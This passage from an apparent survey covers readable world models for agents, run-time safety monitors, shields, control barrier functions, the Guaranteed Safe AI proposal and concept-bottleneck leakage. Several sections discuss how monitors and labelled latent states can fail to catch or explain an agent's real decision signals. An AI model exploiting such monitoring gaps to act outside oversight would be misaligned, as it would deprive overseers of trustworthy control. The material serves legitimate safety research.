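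The engineer can predict how the edit will change the agent's plan. Suppose the player stands on square 5 of a corridor, with a red key on square 2, a blue key on square 6, a red door on square 10 and the exit on square 11. Under the old rule, the shortest plan is to walk six squares right, picking up the blue key on the way. Under the new rule, the player must walk three squares left for the red key and then nine squares right. The first move should therefore change from right to left. If the player still goes right, the planner is not using the edited rule, or the program has a mistake elsewhere.

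The record also fits a different edit, in which a red door needs a red key but a blue door opens with any key. The two edits differ only in what happens when a player holding just a red key touches a blue door, which never occurred in the recorded game. An engineer can find this case by reading both edits, and then test it. It would be much harder to find by comparing the weights of two neural networks.

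### Letting a language model write the program

VGDL keeps EMPA's search manageable, but many games can't be described in it. Large language models make it practical to search a much broader language such as Python. They are trained on so much code that they can generate a plausible program without going through the possibilities one by one.

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) used a language model to write an agent's world model as a Python program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the language model writes code for the states, actions, transitions and rewards. A planner then runs the code without calling the language model again. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, this separation lets people inspect, replay and verify the code independently of the model that wrote it.

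WorldCoder looks for a program that explains the agent's past interactions and is optimistic about the reward the agent can achieve. Suppose no door has opened so far. A program in which doors never open explains everything the agent has seen, but if the exit is behind a door, no plan can reach it under that program. A program in which some key opens the door fits the same events and gives the agent something to try. This optimism helps exploration, but it can leave untested guesses in the program alongside rules that experience supports. A reader needs the recorded events as well as the code to tell them apart.

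Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on gridworlds (simple games played on a board of squares) and on task planning. They report that it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that use a language model to choose their actions.

### Combining hundreds of small programs

A single program becomes hard to write as the number of rules grows. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter language model failed to write a correct program once more than about eight rules interacted. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a language model for hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. One expert might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left gives the player a velocity of −2.

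The experts jointly predict the next observation:

P(next | history) ∝ p₁(next | history)^θ₁ × p₂(next | history)^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives to the next observation, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. Training chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable and removes experts with very low weights. An expert whose condition doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect on the prediction.

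Suppose the player presses left while touching a wall, and the horizontal velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. An expert on movement gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An expert on walls gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The movement expert has a weight of 1 and the wall expert a weight of 2. For each velocity, the model raises each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives 11%, 88% and 1%, so the model predicts that the player will probably stay put.

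PoE-World also learns tests from data for whether a scene is physically possible. Although the tests are learned, the model enforces them as hard constraints by giving impossible scenes a probability of zero.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the agent has collected a key, which requires a long sequence of jumps and climbs. PoE-World and WorldCoder learned from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames of each original game and at most 3,000 further steps of play. PPO is a standard method that trains a neural network to choose actions without a world model.

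| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best among the agents with little experience, though it still lost badly at Pong. Its scores of 100 make it look more reliable than it was: in a separate count, its planner succeeded in five of nine attempts at the original Montezuma's Revenge and four of nine at the altered version.

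Without the hard constraints, the planner succeeded in only two of nine attempts at each version of the game. On the original game, the model predicted 30% of next observations correctly without the constraints and 31% with them, so comparing prediction accuracy alone would have missed the benefit. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints keep poor predictions just accurate enough for long plans.

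PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. The shorter program is easier to read but much less accurate, since it let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which the real game doesn't allow. A person is unlikely to read 4,000 lines and work out how all the experts interact, so a more practical approach is to start from a single prediction and list the experts whose conditions applied at that moment and their weights.

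### Giving the agent abstract plans

Python can express much more than VGDL, but a planner that simulates every step is slow. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with TheoryCoder, an agent that plans at two levels. People write its abstract actions, such as "push a box into a hole", including the conditions each one needs and the results it should have. A language model, GPT-4o, writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each basic move. A first planner chooses a sequence of abstract actions, and a second uses the Python program to find the moves that carry out each one. When an action has an unexpected result, TheoryCoder sends the predicted and actual results to GPT-4o to correct the program.

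The researchers compared TheoryCoder with o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that planned the moves directly. Each system could call its language model up to six times per level. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes into holes, and in Push Boulders, the player clears a path through poison. In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions, such as to unlock a door. In Baba Is You, the player changes the rules by pushing words around. For example, arranging the words "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag.

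| Game | Levels | Solved by o1 | Calls by o1 | Solved by TheoryCoder | Calls by TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 49 | 17 | 2 |
| Baba Is You | 13 | 8 | 39 | 13 | 7 |

TheoryCoder had the advantage of abstract actions written by people. But on Baba Is You, o1 failed four of the 13 levels even when the researchers gave it the true rules and the abstract plan that would win each level. Its difficulty there was in working out the moves, which TheoryCoder left to an ordinary search algorithm. The comparison doesn't show how later language models would do.

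TheoryCoder's corrections are easy to follow because each one changes the code. In one level of Baba Is You, pushing a rock into a substance called goop removes both. GPT-4o first added a rule that removed only the rock. Next it made the goop disappear when the player's character touched it. Its third change concerned the flag and was unrelated to the problem. The fourth correctly removed both the rock and the goop. A person watching the edits could have spotted the mistake after the first one.

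The abstract actions speed up planning, but people have to write them carefully. In one Sokoban level, they cut planning time from 150 seconds to 0.4. The designers had to add a condition that no box gets stuck, because otherwise the agent could push one box into a hole while trapping another in a corner.

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues removed most of this work in TheoryCoder-2, described in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026). Its designers give the language model a description of the goal and a few examples of abstract actions from an unrelated toy problem. The language model then writes new abstract actions, which the agent reuses in later tasks. For instance, TheoryCoder-2 learned to pick up objects in one BabyAI level and to unlock doors in another, then combined the two in a harder level with several rooms. It solved two of three layouts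 of that level, more than any other system tested, and every system failed the third.

Across 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. WorldCoder used 438,000, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that planned moves directly, used 157,000. TheoryCoder-2 used fewer tokens than o4-mini only because it reused what it had learned on earlier tasks. When the researchers made it start afresh on every task, it solved the same tasks but used 268,000 tokens.

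### Core knowledge as a vocabulary for puzzles

ARC, the set of puzzles that Chollet designed around Spelke's work, is a natural test for rules based on core knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes FairlySymbolic, a solver with no neural network.

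Each candidate solution has a parser, which divides the grid into objects and finds relations such as touching, containment and symmetry. It also has a program that changes the objects and a projector that draws the result. The solver starts with simple candidates and repeatedly alters and combines the best ones. It identifies wrong answers that are nearly right by comparing the number, colours, shapes and positions of objects as well as individual cells. If several candidates reproduce every example, it prefers the simplest.

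In one puzzle, coloured dots have to move until they touch a grey bar and then turn grey. The solver found a program with two rules:

1. Slide every object except the largest towards the largest until something blocks it.
2. Recolour every object grey.

A person can read this program and confirm that it matches the examples. However, another program that matched every example failed on the new grid. It extended lines from isolated cells until they reached another object. The new grid, unlike the examples, had extra cells in the path of these lines, so the program drew connections that the puzzle's designer had not intended. Replaying the examples could not have revealed the mistake, just as the recorded game could not show whether a red key opens a blue door.

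Favole and colleagues found that longer programs were less reliable. They took the puzzles for which a program reproduced every example and counted how many the solver also got right on the new grid.

| Rules in the program | Puzzles also solved on the new grid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 or more | 47% |

Harder puzzles may need longer programs. But a search that allows longer programs covers far more candidates, so more of them match the examples by accident. If each wrong program has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a search through 1,000 wrong programs will probably find no accidental match, while a search through a billion will find about 1,000.

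FairlySymbolic solved 110 of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and 3 of 120 on ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor. The strongest neural systems do much better.

Some of the failures occur because the solver lacks an operation it needs. In one puzzle, the grid contains a legend that shows which colour each object should become. The solver has no operation for applying a legend, so it found a program that fitted the examples without using the actual rule. To find such gaps, the researchers tested the solver on ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles grouped by concept, and added operations until its score rose from 37% to 99%. The number of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles it solved then rose from 73 to 110, but the number of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles stayed at 3.

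The finished language has 55 kinds of action, including drawing outlines and completing patterns, and the parser has 44 settings. This is far more than Spelke attributes to infants. The results are therefore evidence about a vocabulary that people developed partly by trial and error, and only weak evidence about core knowledge.

### Rules depend on how the objects are described

A rule about keys and doors is useful only if the agent can tell which things are keys and doors. PoE-World relies on separate software to find the objects in each Atari frame. That software was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. TheoryCoder and TheoryCoder-2 receive a written list of objects and their properties. None of these systems shows that an agent could learn readable rules directly from camera images.

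A correct list of the objects in a state can still lead a language model to write incorrect programs. TheoryCoder-2 needs small programs that decide whether an abstract statement such as "the door is open" is true of a particular state. At first, BabyAI's states listed open and closed doors as two different kinds of object, and the language model wrote programs based on wrong assumptions, such as that a door vanishes from the list when it opens. When Ahmed and colleagues listed each door as one object that could be open or closed, the programs were consistently correct. An engineer checking such an agent therefore has to read the definition of "open" as well as the rules that use the word.

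FairlySymbolic adjusts its parser along with its rules, so it can change what counts as an object. For instance, two green shapes that touch only at their corners can count as one object or two. This makes the solver more flexible, but the same rule can do different things in different puzzles. "Delete the largest object" might remove both shapes under one parser and only one of them under another.

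### Priors that come from a language model

EMPA's main assumptions are written down. Its designers chose the 14 effects, made every set of rules equally likely at the start and assumed that the same contact always has the same effect. When a language model writes the rules, its training makes it favor some programs over others, and nobody can list those preferences.

This makes it hard to tell how much such an agent learns from experience. Ahmed and colleagues point out that language models can know a lot about particular games. Pong, Montezuma's Revenge, Sokoban and Baba Is You are well known, so a language model may know many of their rules before it sees a move. Tsividis and colleagues reduced this problem for their human players by replacing pictures with plain blocks. A similar test for language models would give the objects meaningless names and check whether the models still found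 the same rules. The altered Atari games don't test this, because they change the number and arrangement of objects without hiding what the objects are.

Language models can also add false rules. For example, WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge included bullets, which may have come from other games in the model's training data, though Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that the mistake survived because a single program gives the learner no way to reduce the influence of one faulty part.

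An engineer can check a rule by replaying the recorded events that test it, wherever the rule came from. But if no recorded event tests a rule, only the language model's training supports it. Programmers already use coverage tools to see which lines of a program ran during a test. An engineer could replay the agent's experience with one of these tools and treat every line that never ran as a guess. This would still miss some untested cases. In the example with the keys, the line that removes a door ran for both colours of door, so the tool would mark it as tested even though nobody had tried a red key on a blue door.

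## Proofs and run-time monitors based on a physical model

A coverage tool can find the untested lines of a learned program, but an agent may have to run one of those lines while it is driving a car. Engineers can guard against this by checking each action against a small physical model before the agent carries it out. The check uses only the physical state and the proposed action, so the agent's *policy*, the part that chooses actions, can be a neural network that nobody can read.

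### Checking a car's next move

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s towards a lorry stopped 45 m ahead. A car with speed v that brakes at B m/s² stops in v²/(2B) metres. Braking at 5 m/s², this car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop, so the 45 m gap passes the check.

The monitor also has to account for the distance the car covers before the policy's next decision. Suppose the policy chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and always chooses 2 m/s². The monitor adds the distance the car would travel in that time to the distance it would then need to stop. If the total exceeds the gap, the monitor rejects the action and substitutes the fastest alternative that passes the same test.

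| Time | Gap | Speed | Action considered | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 45.00 m | 20.0 m/s | Accelerate | 42.81 m | Allow |
| 0.1 s | 42.99 m | 20.2 m/s | Accelerate | 43.65 m | Refuse |
| 0.1 s | 42.99 m | 20.2 m/s | Hold speed | 42.82 m | Allow |
| 0.2 s | 40.97 m | 20.2 m/s | Hold speed | 42.82 m | Refuse |
| 0.2 s | 40.97 m | 20.2 m/s | Brake | 40.80 m | Allow |

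If the car keeps braking, it stops 17 cm from the lorry.

A short proof shows that a car that starts safe stays safe, whatever the policy does. The car counts as safe if its stopping distance is no longer than the gap. While the car brakes, both distances shrink by v metres per second, so braking keeps a safe car safe. The monitor allows any other action only if the car will still be safe afterwards.

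If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it hits the lorry at about 6 m/s even if it brakes at once. The proof is valid but no longer applies, because it is about a car that can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor also needs the correct gap and speed, which an agent with a camera has to estimate from images.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automatically compute such a monitor, called a *shield*, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

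One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. After opening or closing, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy, while the shield ensures that the tank never overflows or runs dry.

The shield has to account for how much the water level can change before the valve may switch again. If the valve opens at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank can reach 100 litres before the valve may close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. If the valve closes at 3 litres, the tank can run dry before the valve may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

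An algorithm finds these limits by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses any flow that the model permits, and the shield chooses the valve setting. The algorithm discards every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force the tank into a discarded one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to discard. The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, so it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

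A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished learning. However, a shield that replaces actions has to stay on permanently, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields. In a simple driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change the agent's performance. However, the shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the game's simulator, while the agent received only the screen image.

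Shielding affected what some agents learned. In one grid world, an agent found the best route only if it gave the shield three ranked actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. Other shielded agents stayed safe but settled on worse routes.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of the environment. If a leak drains another litre per second from the tank, the tank can be empty two seconds after the valve closes at 4 litres, one second before the valve is allowed to reopen.

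### Control barrier functions

A water tank with a two-position valve suits a game with a few hundred states. For a car with continuous controls, engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function h of the physical state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control. Then h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available u that satisfies

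∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets the system approach the boundary of the safe set, but more and more slowly. If α(h) = kh, then h never falls below h(0)e^(−kt), so it cannot become negative.

For the car, let d be the gap, u the acceleration and h = d − v²/(2B), the distance to spare after an emergency stop. The inequality becomes

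−v − vu/B ≥ −kh, or u ≤ B(kh/v − 1)

With a gap of 45 m, a speed of 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², h is 5 m. If k is 1 per second, the limit is 5 × (5/20 − 1) = −3.75 m/s², so the car has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder. If k is 4 per second, the limit is 0 and the car may hold its speed. A *safety filter* applies the permitted acceleration closest to the policy's output, so with k = 1 it replaces an output of 2 m/s² with −3.75 m/s².

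In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) explain that earlier methods were too restrictive because they did not allow h to fall at all. In the example, k would be zero, and the car would have to brake fully even with the lorry 500 m away. They applied their version to simulated cruise control and lane keeping. They made safety a hard constraint and goals such as the desired speed soft ones, so the car slows down when the two conflict.

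*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the control has to appear in the rate of change of h, or the inequality cannot restrict it. The obvious choice, h = d, fails because the gap d shrinks at the rate v, whatever the acceleration is at that instant.

The familiar rule of staying two seconds from the lorry, h = d − 2v, also fails. At 45 m and 20 m/s the car satisfies the rule, but with k = 1 the filter requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* and derive ways to certify, for linear systems, that the filter will always have a permitted action.

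A six-second rule never requires braking harder than 5 m/s² at speeds up to 30 m/s, but at 20 m/s it keeps the car 120 m from the lorry, three times its stopping distance. *Correct-by-construction* methods can also be too cautious. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey, describes one that could use only affine barrier functions, which have straight boundaries like that of the six-second rule, and calls the results overly conservative.

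A filter that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from finishing its task. If the robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the filter may cancel its forward motion and leave it stuck in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and paths that run off to infinity.

### Monitoring the model as well as the action

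Shields and barrier functions don't help if the road is wetter than their models assume. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) therefore added a second monitor that checks whether the physical world still behaves as the proof assumes. They call the method *justified speculative control*.

It starts with a proof in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. The proved statement has the form

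start → [(control; physics)*] safe

The star means "repeated any number of times". The formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state, it stays safe however many times it takes a permitted action and then moves according to the equations. The same logic has been used to verify rules for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, according to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024).

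Software then derives two monitors from the proved model. The controller monitor checks whether the model permits a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the model's equations allow the change from the previous state to the new one under the chosen action. While the model monitor's check passes, the agent may choose only permitted actions. If the check fails, the agent may try anything, because the permitted actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong.

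A car that brakes from 20 m/s for 0.1 seconds should slow to 19.5 m/s on the dry road. On the wet road it slows only to 19.6 m/s, and the model monitor can detect the difference, but only once the car brakes. If the car first brakes 45 m from the lorry, the warning comes too late to avoid a collision. A real monitor also has to tolerate sensor noise, and one that ignored speed errors of up to 0.2 m/s would miss this 0.1 m/s difference.

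Lifting every restriction is risky here too, because full braking is still the car's best action on the wet road, even though nobody can prove that it is enough. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on Fulton and Platzer's method, derives a fallback policy together with the controller monitor, and its proofs contain parameters. The braking proof could treat B as a parameter, since it holds for any positive B, and the monitor could insert a cautious value for the current road. With B = 4, the monitor would limit the car to 19 m/s at a distance of 45 m.

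Fulton and Platzer tested their method on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. They trained one agent with the monitors and one without, then ran each from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Outcome | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
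| Fell behind and lost the leading car | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitored agent avoided every crash, but it lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the other agent, but their table contradicts this. Their proved model permits falling behind, since a car that keeps increasing its distance from the leading car never crashes.

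The monitors may not fully explain why the monitored agent fell behind. When the unmonitored agent avoided a crash, it also fell behind 97% of the time. Neither agent learned to follow well, so the experiment is poor evidence of how much monitors would hinder a competent driver.

In another test, the simulator broke the model's assumptions by randomly shifting the gap by two units with a probability of 5%. The monitored agent crashed from 5 starting states and the unmonitored one from 10,561. The theorem doesn't cover this situation, so the result is experimental evidence that the monitors can still help when the model is slightly wrong.

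### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this approach from cars and tanks to advanced AI in general. They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a highly capable system, because testers may miss a serious failure and a system may behave differently once it is in use. Their proposal has three components:

- In the braking example, the **world model** is the equation for stopping distance.
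- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, such as that the gap never falls below zero.
- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

People have to be able to trust the world model, even if the AI itself is unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by the safety they would offer. A black-box simulator ranks low, a causal model fully audited by experts ranks higher, and a model that is provably a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still. They note that large language models could write such models as programs, as in WorldCoder.

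The specification may be harder to write than the world model. "The gap never falls below zero" is exact, but "never give harmful advice" is not, because "harmful" is vague and what counts as harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving the advice. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They also suggest starting with narrower tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

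### People and open environments

Many specifications require a model of what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and proving that the AI is safe whichever one the person does.

This keeps the model readable, but the size of the set determines whether the result is useful. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 10 m ahead and the model allows them to step out at any moment. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² must then slow to 10 m/s. If the pedestrian is 1 m ahead, it must slow to about 3 m/s, so on a crowded street it would barely move. If the designer assumes that pedestrians facing away from the road stay on the pavement, the car can go faster, but the guarantee fails when one of them steps backwards.

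Another objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

**A model can include its own uncertainty.** If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of an hour's safety is under 3%. The true probability may be much higher, since most modelling errors don't cause accidents. But a 99% guarantee would need an ε below about one in 3.5 million, and someone would have to establish that number by testing.

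**A dangerous AI would have to predict the world well to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably**, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, people might not be able to read the AI's model, and a verifier might not be able to analyse it. The AI also needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the AI might take.

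**Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world.** An explicit model at least shows people what the assumptions are. This is the strongest of the replies. In the wet road example, an engineer who reads "B = 5" knows which number to question. The reply supports writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them for an open environment.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose run-time monitors much like Fulton and Platzer's. If the monitors detect that the car has left the conditions its model covers, a backup system takes over and enforces a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions.

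### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through *Safeguarded AI*, a programme led by Dalrymple with a budget of £59 million. Technical Area 1 was to develop a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proof checking. Technical Area 2 was to fund a dedicated team to research the machine-learning capabilities the approach needed.

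In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why, shortly before applications closed, it had stopped selecting that team. Frontier AI had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the capabilities to be developed without the programme. ARIA moved its effort to a more ambitious version of Technical Area 1 and later announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

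Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she recalls that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. It also accepts further proposals on a rolling basis and reviews them every quarter.

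Software is a sensible place to start because programs are written in a formal language, so a verifier needs a much smaller model of the outside world. For the same reason, success with software would do little to answer the objection about modelling people. Even software proofs depend on some physics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

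### Verifying a world model while the agent learns it

An agent in a changing environment cannot rely on a model that engineers verified only once. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that current methods for verification during learning usually need an accurate model in advance or fully known equations, or fail to scale to large problems. He proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse throughout training.

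His example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. A logical specification, "eventually deliver and always avoid collisions", supplies both the reward for training and the property to verify. As the robot learns, it keeps estimating how reliable its world model is in each part of the warehouse. Suppose it discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified because there are too few observations to support the prediction.

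Delgrange suggests building on *safe policy improvement*, a method that keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under all of them. The braking car could use a similar rule. If its data fit braking strengths of 4, 5 and 6 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s could be 50, 40 or 33 m. With a 45 m gap, the car would have to drive more slowly until further braking data ruled out 4 m/s².

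If a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a new world model as a program. A verifier would check the program and return any counterexamples so that the language model could correct it. WorldCoder has no such verifier. Since a proof covers only the world model, the robot would also need reliable estimates of that model's error. Delgrange acknowledges that present estimates are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored everywhere. His paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a complete system.

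### Finding physical errors in generated video

Some world models generate video, which researchers have begun to use to train and evaluate robots. A video has no equations on which to base a proof, but a person can still look for evidence that it breaks physical laws. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this search.

Suppose the prompt asks for a video of a basketball that bounces on the floor and rebounds from a rigid wall. Before VeriPhy processes any frames, a language model turns the prompt into a list of claims to check, such as that the ball doesn't enter the wall and that the sound of the impact coincides with the contact. Other models then track the ball, estimate depth and detect sounds. VeriPhy applies fixed rules to the results to label each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. It judges the video implausible if any claim is contradicted, and gives no verdict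 if none is contradicted but at least one is unknown.

VeriPhy records the measurements, the moment in the video and the rule behind each decision. If it reports that a ball went through a wall, a person can go to that moment and check whether the ball really did or the tracking failed.

Xu and colleagues tested VeriPhy on 149 videos in which people had recorded 304 flaws, and it found 228 of them (75%). A published method that asks a yes-or-no question about each claim found 164. The same underlying model found 222 when the researchers simply asked it to look for flaws, so VeriPhy's procedure hardly improved detection. Its advantage is that people can check the evidence for each verdict.

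The researchers also used these videos while developing VeriPhy, so it may do worse on new ones. The test did not measure how often VeriPhy reports flaws that aren't there. A robotics team could use it to discard bad training videos, but it missed a quarter of the known flaws, so the team could not assume that the remaining videos obey the laws of physics.

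## Whether the readable part explains the agent's decisions

Unlike VeriPhy's recorded measurements, which determine its verdicts, an agent's readable latent state may not determine its actions. A driving agent's state can contain an accurate entry marked "gap to the lorry", and the agent can brake at sensible moments, while the signal to brake comes from another part of the network. An engineer who explained the braking by that entry would be wrong, and might never discover the mistake by observing ordinary driving.

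Information can affect the agent's action through an unlabelled branch that bypasses the readable entries. A labelled entry can also carry information that its label doesn't describe. And the perception network can fill in an entry wrongly, so that sound reasoning starts from a false premise.

### The concept bottleneck

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two networks:

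ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g takes an image x and estimates the values ĉ of a list of concepts that people chose. The network f computes the answer ŷ from those estimates alone. In one task, x is an X-ray of a knee, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. In the other, the concepts are 112 features of a bird, such as wing colour, and the answer is one of 200 species.

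The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the X-rays, the best versions had a typical error of 0.42, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best version got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite that entry, and f then computes a new answer. Koh and colleagues simulated such a doctor by copying true values from the dataset, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error to about 0.3. A linear probe on an ordinary network doesn't allow such corrections because, even if it reads a concept accurately, nobody knows how to change only that concept in the network.

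The corrections helped less when f had learned from g's estimates instead of from the true concepts. In one version, f and g trained together on a loss that gave the concepts very little weight, and replacing g's estimates with the true concepts slightly increased the error. f had learned to use the entries for something other than the concepts they were labeled with.

### Extra signals in a labelled entry

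Suppose a car's latent state has an entry for "obstacle ahead", and the perception network gives it a value of 0.99 for a lorry and 0.95 for a pedestrian. A person reads both as "yes", but the rest of the agent can tell them apart and brake harder for one than the other. Researchers call this *leakage*. Formally, an entry Ĉ leaks information about the answer Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

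In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their model classified digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a model that used only those true values could do no better than 50%. Their model scored 69%. It used the estimated probability of each concept, and the probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like one, so it also carries information about the digit's shape. The researchers had finished training the concept network before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so the task could not have caused the leakage.

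In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had labelled entries for only two of them. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. The signs of two numbers settle the answer when they agree and leave it at 50–50 when they differ. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are therefore undecided, so a quarter of the yes–no pairs are ties and the best possible AUC from those signs alone is 0.875. The concept model scored 0.999, so its two labelled entries must have carried nearly all the information it needed about the third number.

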